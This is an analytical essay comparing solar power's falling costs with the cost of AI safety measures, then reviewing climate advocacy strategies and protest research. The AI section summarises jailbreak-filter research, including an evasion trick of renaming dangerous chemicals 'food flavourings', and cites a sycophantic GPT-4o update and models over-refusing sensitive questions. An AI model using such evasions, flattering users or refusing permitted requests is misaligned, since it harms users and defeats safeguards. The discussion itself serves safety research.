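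The €35 billion was a very expensive way to cut Germany's own emissions. But by 2018 companies were bidding to build German solar farms for less than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and buyers in India and Brazil, who had paid nothing towards the early panels, got the lower prices too. Germany had in effect paid for a public good without a treaty. It had also hoped to build its own solar industry, but much of that industry later went bankrupt under Chinese competition. Whether the money was well spent depends on how much of the later fall in cost it caused.

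### Which came first, sales or low costs?

William Nordhaus, who proposed the climate club, argued in a 2009 paper that the experience curve alone can't establish that more production makes a product cheaper. A cheaper product also sells more, and either effect would produce the same pattern in the data.

Suppose that research done elsewhere cuts the cost of a product by 5% a year, and that producers learn nothing from making it. Suppose also that sales would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and that each 1% fall in price adds another 2%. If price falls in line with cost, sales grow by 15% a year, three times as fast as cost falls. Plotting cost against output would then give an exponent b of about one-third, which implies a learning rate of 21%, although the true rate is zero. A government that subsidised the product because of this estimate would increase output without lowering the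 cost of production.

Learning rate calculations can be very misleading, as they are for milk. According to figures in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the cost of milk fell by about 2% a year over 78 years, while cumulative output grew by only about 0.7% a year. Taken literally, this gives a learning rate of 83%. But dairy farmers surely benefited from better breeding, machines and feed that would have arrived without the additional milk production.

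Dardour and colleagues estimate a learning rate for installed solar systems of 34% worldwide, 49% in Europe and 15% in Brazil. Panels are made for the whole world and became cheaper everywhere, but Europe had already installed many by 2010, so its total has doubled fewer times since then. This raises Europe's estimated rate, even though European builders probably did not learn three times as fast as Brazilian ones.

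The best answer to Nordhaus comes from cases in which demand rose for reasons unrelated to price. In 2022, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer studied one such case, American weapons production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered more tanks and aircraft because of the war, whatever they cost. About half of the fall in costs was associated with growing experience and half with the passage of time. If the same was true of solar panels, Germany's payments did reduce costs, but by less than a simple experience curve would imply.

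Kavlak and colleagues' breakdown also suggests that market growth helped lower costs. Nobody would have built a factory making 1,000 megawatts of solar panels a year in 1995, when the whole world bought less than a tenth of that, so economies of scale must have depended on a larger market. It is harder to say how much of the research depended on one. The team estimates that up to 23% of the savings came from outside the solar industry, for example from the computer chip industry's work on silicon.

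### Nuclear plants and other hard cases

The fall in solar power's cost is also unusual. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better drilling and mining have only offset the depletion of the easiest deposits. Equipment that captures CO2 from industrial plants and power stations is no cheaper after fifty years of commercial use.

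Nuclear power is the hardest technology to reconcile with the experience curve because it grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar power has recently. France built 58 large reactors of broadly similar design for a single state-owned customer, seemingly ideal conditions for learning. At a learning rate of 20%, the last should have cost about 27% as much as the first. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that the cost per kilowatt had roughly tripled. In 2015, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque found a smaller rise, using newer figures from the state auditor. They also found that costs fell when builders repeated the same design, but each move to a new, larger model cancelled the saving.

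American nuclear reactors, by contrast, became more expensive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues analysed their costs in much the same way as Trancik's team had analysed those of solar panels. They attributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to factors other than reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision on site. Even when builders repeated a design, later plants usually cost more than the first. Stricter safety rules explain part of this, because builders sometimes had to redo finished work to comply.

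Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt offered an explanation in 2020 that classifies technologies by design complexity and by how much each unit has to be customised for its site or user. Solar panels are simple and standardised, so a factory makes millions of identical panels and can test a change within days. Wind turbines are more complex and need some adapting to their site, and their cost has fallen more slowly. A nuclear plant has many parts that must work together, and its builders have to adapt it to local ground conditions, regulations and suppliers.

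The number of units built also matters. At full output, one large reactor produces as much power as about 2.5 million solar panels. Doubling the number of reactors ten times, starting from one, would take 1,024 reactors, more than the world has ever built.

IRENA's figures are consistent with this explanation. Electricity from hydropower plants costs 41% more than in 2010, and electricity from geothermal plants costs 53% more. Engineers have to design these plants around a particular river or rock formation, though worse sites and more expensive finance may also have contributed to the increases. Malhotra and Schmidt already knew how the costs of solar and nuclear power had changed when they drew up their categories, so technologies whose costs are still uncertain, such as small reactors made in factories, will be a better test of the explanation. Customisation is also partly a choice. South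 Korea kept building similar reactors with the same companies, and its reported costs fell.

### New energy on top of old

Cheap clean energy has not yet brought a lasting fall in emissions. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected drop of 0.4% in fossil CO2 for 2026, but the estimate ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Most of the projected drop comes from oil, because of the Iran conflict, while the Global Carbon Project expects coal emissions to rise by 0.6%. It projects small declines in China, the United States and the European Union, and a 4.4% rise in India. Total CO2 emissions, including those from land use, are projected to reach a record high.

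Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports that wind and solar power grew fivefold over the past decade, but people also used 6% more coal, 9% more oil and 21% more gas. Fossil fuels still provided 86% of the world's energy in 2025. Renewables other than hydropower added 3.3 exajoules of supply that year, more than any other single source, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Oil, gas and coal together added 6.0 exajoules. Low-emission sources met nearly 60% of the growth in energy demand by the International Energy Agency's figures, compared with about 39% by the Energy Institute's (Modern Power Systems, 2026).

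Such totals exaggerate the role of fossil fuels, because engines and power stations waste much of the energy in them as heat. Carbon Brief suggests that perhaps two-thirds of the new fossil energy is wasted. The extra 6.0 exajoules would then provide about 2 exajoules of useful energy, less than the renewables did, although burning the fuel emits CO2 for the wasted energy too.

Clean energy has begun to replace fossil fuels in electricity generation. In 2025 clean generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours and electricity demand grew by 849, according to figures from the think tank Ember in Newsday (2026). Aris (2026) notes in *Low-carbon sources met all of 2025's electricity demand growth* that power from coal and oil fell by more than power from gas rose. Clean generation outgrew demand by only 38 terawatt-hours, about 0.1% of the world's electricity, but in most earlier years it had grown more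 slowly than demand.

Emissions would probably be much higher without clean energy. Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable power, including old hydroelectric dams, avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. They assume that countries would otherwise have generated just as much electricity from their existing mix of coal and gas. This probably overstates the effect, since people would have used less electricity if it had cost more, and some countries would have built nuclear plants.

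Existing coal plants can stay open even when new solar farms are cheap, because their owners have already paid for them and will run them as long as the electricity sells for more than the fuel and upkeep. Wind power with batteries now costs less than running existing coal and gas plants in several large economies, including China and Germany, but many plants have contracts or government protection. Electricity also supplies only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use directly. Most ships, aircraft, steelworks and home boilers burn fuel, and their owners would have to replace the equipment before cheap solar power could help.

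Growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief. Emissions from fossil fuels will keep rising in most years until that share passes 100%.

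## Whether safer AI can become cheap in the same way

Once solar power was cheap, people bought it to save money, including many who did not care about the climate. Jacob Steinhardt's 2026 case for measuring AI risk has a second half about cost, which hopes for the same effect in AI. A *safety cost* is the money, time, compute or performance that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. If safety costs fell as solar costs did, companies would need much less pressure to be careful. The argument has five premises:

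1. Developers can choose a safe practice in place of an unsafe one.
2. The safe practice gets cheaper as people use it more.
3. Someone pays for the early stage, when it is expensive.
4. Its cost falls fast enough to keep up with AI's growing capabilities.
5. Once it is cheap, everyone who could cause serious harm adopts it.

The last premise mattered little for solar power, because one coal plant that stays open adds very little warming. It matters more for AI, since a single dangerous system could do far more harm.

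### Cheaper tests and audits

Steinhardt mainly wants to lower the cost of checking AI systems. METR often spends months of staff time on one set of tests, because people have to attempt the tasks for comparison, run many trials and read the results to see why a model failed. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, makes software that automates part of this work. Steinhardt reports that the software's costs have fallen and its quality has risen with use, as Wright's law predicts, but gives no figures.

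Companies don't want outside auditors to see their model weights, training data or logs, because trade secrets could leak. One remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The company loads its model, the auditor loads a test, and only the result comes out. Cryptographic proofs could also let a company prove that it trained a model in a certain way without revealing the data. If these methods mature, companies will lose a good reason to refuse audits.

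Steinhardt expects that once testing is cheap, pressure from customers and fear of lawsuits will lead companies to do much of the remaining work of making AI safer. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, but less so for a small chance of catastrophe, because a company that finds such a risk with a cheap test still has to pay to fix it.

### An addition, not a replacement

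A solar farm replaces a coal plant, but an AI safety check usually replaces nothing, so the company pays for it on top of running the same model. Cheaper production alone can bring the cost of such a check close to zero, but it cannot make the check save money. If coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and solar power falls from $100 to $44, a buyer who once paid $40 extra for solar now saves $16. If a safety check falls from 20% of the cost of running a model to 1%, the company still saves 1% by leaving it out.

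The nearest equivalent in climate policy is equipment that captures CO2 from a power station. It makes the electricity more expensive without making it more useful, so owners seldom install it unless someone pays them or a law requires it.

Developers can have a commercial reason to make AI safer when the same work improves the product, as training on human feedback did. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the compute used to build GPT-3. The method also made models less likely to produce offensive or false text, and no government had to require it, because customers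 wanted a model that followed instructions.

But this training only encourages what the people rating the answers can see and like. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, partly because of training on their thumbs-up ratings. Other safety measures make the product slightly worse for ordinary customers. For most of them, the only effect of a filter against biological weapons is an occasional wrong refusal. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on questions about 16 countries and found that the models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions, compared with 12.4% of harmless ones.

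A true substitute would be a different kind of AI that customers liked at least as much. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is working on a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without having goals of its own. This might suit a chemist who wants to know whether a compound is toxic, but not a business that wants an agent to do its accounts.

### What safety has cost so far

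The best figures on falling safety costs come from Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote rules describing allowed and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of each, and used the examples to train two filters, one for users' questions and one for the model's answers. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filters and 14% without them. The filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and led the system to refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests.

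Attackers then found ways past filters that read questions and answers separately. For example, they could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared three newer designs with the older system. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight dangerous questions.

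| Design | Compute cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 8.9 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a better filter | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Checking questions and answers together improved security but took 50% more compute. The team then reduced compute by having a lightweight filter screen every conversation and pass only about 10% to a more demanding one. The last design uses a probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it generates text. For a typical mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

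Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The share would probably be higher for a small one. It is uncertain how much security improved from the third design to the fourth, because the comparison rests on five breaches in one test and one breach in the other. Expert attackers working outside the main test also broke the third design. Still, the compute added by the filters fell by a factor of more than 20 in about a year, without any sign that the filters became weaker.

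Accumulated use can't explain this. At a learning rate of 20%, a fall from 23.7% to 1% takes about 14 doublings, so the filters' total use would have had to grow about 19,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. The savings came from redesign and from better underlying models. One newer model made the expensive filter three times cheaper. This is encouraging, because research also appears to have done more than routine production to make solar panels cheap. But it means that more use would not by itself make other safeguards cheaper.

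Safety training has another cost, since it can make a model worse at other things. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this loss, often called the alignment tax, as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. If the score drops from 80 to 77, the tax is 3 points. If training improves the score, the tax is negative.

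The tax varies in size and is sometimes negative. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human feedback lowered small models' scores on many tests but raised those of larger ones, which suggests the tax might disappear as models grow. However, *The Alignment Veto* measured a related problem, extra refusals of sensitive questions, in 17 models and found that the training method mattered more than model size, which had no clear relation to refusals.

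The problem may be worse for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that compared two sets of safety training data. The set that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss. This conclusion fits the 2022 results better than the survey's definition does.

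Researchers are also trying to reduce the tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the part of each safety update that would harm general performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and concentrates on examples of moderate difficulty. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's original training data, which needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general abilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are simple and have little effect on performance. But these teams use different models and tests, so their results can't be read as a trend over time.

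On the available evidence, the price of testing has not fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running standard tests on new models stayed flat or rose, even though the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. New models are larger and generate more text before they answer. Running one software test on some models now costs thousands of dollars.

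Comparing AI with people could become even more expensive. At $100 an hour, paying one person to attempt a half-hour task costs $50, and a week-long task costs $4,000. The tasks that AI can finish are getting about ten times longer each year, so testers who want human comparisons need to automate much of the work just to keep their costs steady.

These data are too limited to estimate an experience curve. There are only two published figures for the compute that the filters add, and they come from different systems, so they can't establish a trend. The curve would also require a measure of cumulative output, but nobody outside the companies knows how much text the filters have processed.

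### Who would pay at first

Solar power had patient early buyers, including the American space programme and German households, which took on about €35 billion in extra costs. AI safety depends more on philanthropy and on the companies themselves. The main funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $0.55 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving.

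Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends the $1.8 billion that all the listed funders expect to give in about 16 days. The comparison is partly unfair because some of Anthropic's compute goes to safety research and much of it serves customers. The true ratio is unknown without figures for what each company spends on safety. A law reserving 25% of compute for safety, the share Lifland and colleagues suggest, would redirect roughly $10 billion a year at Anthropic alone, over five times the funders' total.

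A government or foundation could use subsidies, prizes or purchase commitments to speed up the early stage. Subsidies pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so they suit basic research. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to give about $250 million in this area in 2026. Its aims, according to OpenAI, include independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, which is a reason for other funders to support testing as well.

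*Prizes* pay only for success, but judges must be able to recognise it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that defeated its first filters, and invited 405 people to try. This worked because an attacker either got the forbidden answers or did not. A prize for making superhuman AI controllable would be much harder to judge, because a system might behave well until the test was over.

Under a *purchase commitment*, buyers promise in advance to buy a product that meets a stated standard. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet and other companies promised $925 million for removing CO2 from the air, a service very few customers would otherwise buy. Governments could make a similar promise to buy thorough safety tests. Steinhardt notes that most buyers now want tests for offensive language, false statements and compliance with rules, while demand for tests of subtler failures is only beginning. A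 large early order could help testers hire staff and build tools, but the buyer would need to define a good test as clearly as a tonne of CO2 is defined. Regulation can also create demand, as it did for CFC substitutes.

### Danger gets cheaper too

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of solar power ever did. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of maths, science and games. That price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and after two years the decline slows to less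 than fivefold a year.

Other estimates are lower. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measure companies' list prices for AI of constant quality. The table applies each rate to a job that AI can do today for $1 million.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 92% | about $6,000 |
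| Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | $10,000–40,000 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 70% | $90,000 |
| Zhu | 40% | $360,000 |

The first two estimates track the lowest price of getting a given result, while the others track prices across the market. Zhu finds that market prices did not fall between January and July 2026, and finds no clear fall in the price of a completed task. The lowest price is the better guide to misuse, because a criminal needs only one model that works. But it may exaggerate how quickly difficult work gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on standard tests and seem more brittle elsewhere. Investors also cover many AI companies' losses, so some prices may be below cost.

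Solar power competed with fossil fuels whose costs had barely changed in 140 years, but safer AI has to compete with a product that is getting cheaper, as are its dangerous abilities. If using a model to find serious flaws in hospital software costs $1 million, only governments and rich gangs can afford it, but at $6,000 far more people can. Even with cheap computing, though, someone making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

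These abilities also spread beyond the companies that first control them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. The gap between the best open and closed models overall may have widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, compared with 0.5% in August 2024. Even so, a filter on Anthropic's servers has no effect on an open model running on someone's home computer.

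Suppose that total use of a safety tool doubles every six months and its learning rate is 20%. Its cost would fall tenfold after 10.3 doublings, or a little over five years. If METR's latest trend lasted that long, the tasks AI can finish would become about 150,000 times longer. Five years is too long to extrapolate that trend reliably, but shorter forecasts also leave little time. In Gan's forecast, racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, and the tool's cost would only about halve in that time. Under Gan's common rule they take 69 months, which is long enough for the tenfold fall.

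The example is too pessimistic about tools that researchers can redesign, since Anthropic's filters got more than ten times cheaper in a year. Many safety tools are also AI models, so they get cheaper in dollars whenever AI does, but not necessarily relative to the product. If a filter uses 20% as much compute as the model it guards, it will still add 20% to the computing cost after computing becomes ten times cheaper.

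Whether the safety work that people do now can become cheap depends on how well AI can take it over. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Globaia reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. If AI helped safety researchers just as much, they might keep pace. But many important safety questions, such as how to design a good evaluation, have no answer that a computer can check, and AI is still weaker at those. Faster research would also have to reduce the danger, and the results of Gan's model depend heavily on how much it does, which is unknown.

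### Who would skip a cheap precaution

A company may skip a precaution because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and a precaution lowers its probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution is worth $100 million to society, but only $5 million to the owners of a company worth $5 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. They would buy the precaution for $4 million but not for $10 million. In cases like this, lowering the cost of safety changes what companies do, without a treaty or a tax.

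A precaution that uses little compute can also be expensive because it delays a release. If the delay lasts two weeks and each week's lead over a rival is worth $20 million, the delay costs $40 million, even when the price of the precaution itself falls from $10 million to nothing. Automated testing could shorten the delay, but companies in a close race may be unwilling to wait even a few days.

Companies sometimes neglect precautions that would save them money. The International Energy Agency has repeatedly found that oil and gas companies could stop many methane leaks at no net cost, because they could sell the gas they saved. Many of those leaks continue, perhaps because managers don't know about them or have more profitable uses for their engineers' time. AI companies in a hurry are likely to neglect money-saving precautions too.

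Making safer AI cheap will not persuade people who want to cause harm to use it. A filter against biological weapons that needs only 1% more compute still blocks the help a terrorist wants, so they will look for a model without the filter, or download a model and remove its safeguards. A government that wants AI to find weaknesses in another country's power grid has a similar reason to avoid restrictions.

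Steinhardt's other example, pasteurised milk, resembles AI safety more closely than solar power does, because heating milk adds a step and replaces nothing. Subsidised milk depots showed that there was a market, companies invested, and mandatory standards then greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks. Cheap pasteurisation made the law easier to accept, but the law was still needed. A government could require a 1% filter from every large AI company without harming any of them much. The rule would be much harder to enforce on people who run altered models at home, so for the most dangerous abilities the government would have to act before a developer published the weights.

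## What advocacy groups achieve, and how it is measured

Safety rules like compulsory pasteurisation need people to campaign for them. An *inside strategy* works through officials, experts and companies, as when a researcher helps a senator's staff draft a bill. An *outside strategy* builds public pressure on those people through marches, strikes and letters from voters. Most large movements use both, and one group's tactics can change how people see another group. The *radical flank effect* is the rise or fall in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more extreme ones. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970.

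### Why credit is hard to assign

A campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Laws are especially hard to study because there are few of them. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 50%. That would be a considerable achievement, but the bill will either pass or fail, and either result could easily have happened anyway. To detect the difference reliably, a researcher would need about 380 similar bills with such a campaign and another 380 without one.

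Groups also choose where and when to act, and they tend to march in places that already sympathise with them, so a favourable vote afterwards is weak evidence that the march worked. Sabotage by a small group may also be a result of the attention a moderate rival gets, rather than the cause of it.

Accounts of past campaigns often come from people with a stake in them. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* is by a member of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest. It says San Francisco was forced to ban facial recognition by anger over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom the software had misidentified. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, and Detroit police didn't arrest Williams until January 2020. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads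 in 2021, with making home insulation a political issue and helping moderate groups win policy changes. This is plausible, but British energy bills rose steeply soon afterwards, which gave the government another reason to insulate homes.

Researchers can sometimes use randomized experiments to measure how advocacy affects lawmakers. In an experiment Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported in 2015, constituents phoned a randomly chosen set of Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised a legislator's probability of supporting it by about 12 percentage points. This result may not apply to a national climate law, which is far more contentious, and researchers can't test the effect of a mass movement by random assignment.

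### The American climate bill of 2009–10

The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped most American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It drew heavily on a plan from the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups formed in 2007. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, where no Republican would support it. The Democratic leader gave up on it in July 2010.

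Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blames a strategy that relied too much on bargaining among insiders. A company in USCAP could help write a bill that suited it while also belonging to a business association that fought the bill. The environmental groups could not campaign for tougher terms without the coalition collapsing, so they kept making concessions, such as accepting free permits for polluters.

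The campaign did spend heavily on winning public support. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80–100 million a year, and another group spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. But the advertisements were mostly about jobs and energy independence in general terms, and didn't explain what the bill would do for a family. Opponents cited a specific figure of up to $3,100 a year in extra energy costs. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

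Skocpol compares this with President Obama's health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a national network of unions and community groups, had prepared to campaign for the reform, while the climate bill had no comparable network behind it. Each member of the health network's steering committee had to contribute two staff and at least half a million dollars' worth of resources. When the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, the network pressed nervous members of Congress to pass the reform.

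Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the business coalition was the most effective part of the campaign. He said it ended corporate America's effective veto and did more than anything else to get the bill through the House. In his account, the strategy was sound but failed in execution. Campaigners always knew they needed outside pressure too, he said, but they had to act while Democrats controlled Congress and had no time to build a movement.

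In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, the journalist David Roberts accepted most of Skocpol's diagnosis but not the remedy. Roberts pointed out that the health network never won over a single Republican. It kept Democrats together when they had 60 senators, whereas Democrats from coal and oil states would never have agreed to a carbon cap. Skocpol wanted to build a movement by sending the revenue from a cap to citizens as annual cheques, but Roberts saw almost no evidence that this would excite people. Roberts also thought that the bill might have passed if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then be praising USCAP's strategy.

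Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that the bill was never close to passing. In April 2009 more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted against letting climate legislation pass with a simple majority. Other research points to causes largely outside campaigners' control. In Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013), an economist reports that online searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), describes a study estimating that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

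The comparison with health reform can't settle the argument, because the two bills differed in much more than the networks behind them. It does show that USCAP alone was not enough, which Pooley accepts. We can only guess whether a larger outside campaign would have changed the result.

It is also uncertain how much the bill's failure harmed the climate. The energy analyst Ted Nordhaus observes in *In Defense of Muddling* that American emissions later fell well below the levels the bill would have required. Much of that drop came from cheap natural gas replacing coal. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben complained in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a bill weak enough to pass Congress might achieve too little. The number of laws passed may therefore be the wrong measure of an advocacy group's success.

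### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Public opinion is easier to study than legislation. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants first read about a group with either peaceful or radical tactics, and either a moderate or a radical goal. In the climate experiment, the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations.

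Support for this moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about peaceful ones. The gap is about a seventh of a standard deviation, similar to the effect in the animal rights experiment. A radical goal had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. The radical group became less popular, but support for climate policy did not fall.

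Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour this result. People who read about two groups within minutes of each other are likely to compare them. Outside an experiment, weeks may pass between news stories, and opponents will try to convince the public that the groups are the same.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues tested the effect using a real protest in a 2024 study. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, which wanted Britain to stop approving new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for four days. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result. People who had become more aware of Just Stop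 Oil were also more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group that missed the protest, and a UN climate conference that opened the day before the protest began could have caused some of the rise.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes one in which people read about activists blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the less willing people were to support the activists, join the movement, or back policies such as a carbon tax. Support for moderate groups did not increase. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two further studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which vandalism hurt the activists' image but did not reduce support for climate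 action.

In all of these experiments, radical tactics made the people who used them less popular. The results were mixed on whether the wider cause suffers and whether moderates benefit, and the benefits found were small. All the experiments concerned climate or animal rights, so they are only indirect evidence about protests against AI companies.

### School strikes and German votes

In 2019 Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that Greta Thunberg inspired, held thousands of protests in Germany. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (*The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, 2024) used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county attended nearly 4,000 of them. From one election to the next, the Green Party's vote share rose by an extra 0.76 percentage points in counties where participation was one standard deviation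 higher.

Support for the Greens might have been rising in those counties anyway. To separate the effect of the protests from such a trend, the researchers used rainfall on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. Rain kept some people at home whatever their politics, and counties with a poor turnout that day also had fewer protesters later. If the Greens then did worse in the counties where it had rained, the protests probably increased their support.

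| Method | Extra Green vote, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counties with more and fewer protesters | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Using rainfall, allowing for links between nearby counties | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Using rainfall, without that allowance | 2.34 | −0.15 to 4.83 |

Fabel and colleagues prefer the second estimate to the third because neighbouring counties tend to have similar weather and politics. Even so, the second estimate's interval almost reaches zero. A more convincing finding is that the protests were linked to plans to vote Green only among people who lived with children under 18, as one would expect if teenagers were persuading their parents. Local newspapers also carried about 9% more climate coverage where protest participation was one standard deviation higher.

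The ifo Institute, where several of the researchers work, attributes 0.45 points of the Greens' 6.3-point gain in these elections to the protests, or about 7% of the gain. *Environmental protests and political behaviour*, a separate study of Germany, also finds that protests affect voting, and that the effect grows when people see repeated protests.

None of these studies measures an effect on law. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* mentions that in 2021, after the protests, Germany's Constitutional Court found the government's climate policies insufficient. The government then raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% below the 1990 level. Young activists from the movement had helped bring the case, so their lawsuit clearly contributed to the change. It is harder to tell whether the marches did too, because judges cite the constitution to explain their rulings,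 even if protests influenced them.

### What AI insiders have won

AI safety began among researchers and donors. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff contrast this elite-led project with mass movements such as the climate movement. They add that some of the dangers AI safety addresses may appear only in the future, so people working on it get little feedback on which strategies work.

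The inside strategy has nevertheless produced results. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report safety tests to the government. Britain set up an institute that hired experts from leading AI companies to test models, and other countries followed. Transformer also credits safety advocates with some of the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. But President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, and by the end of the year the EU was planning to weaken and delay parts of its law.

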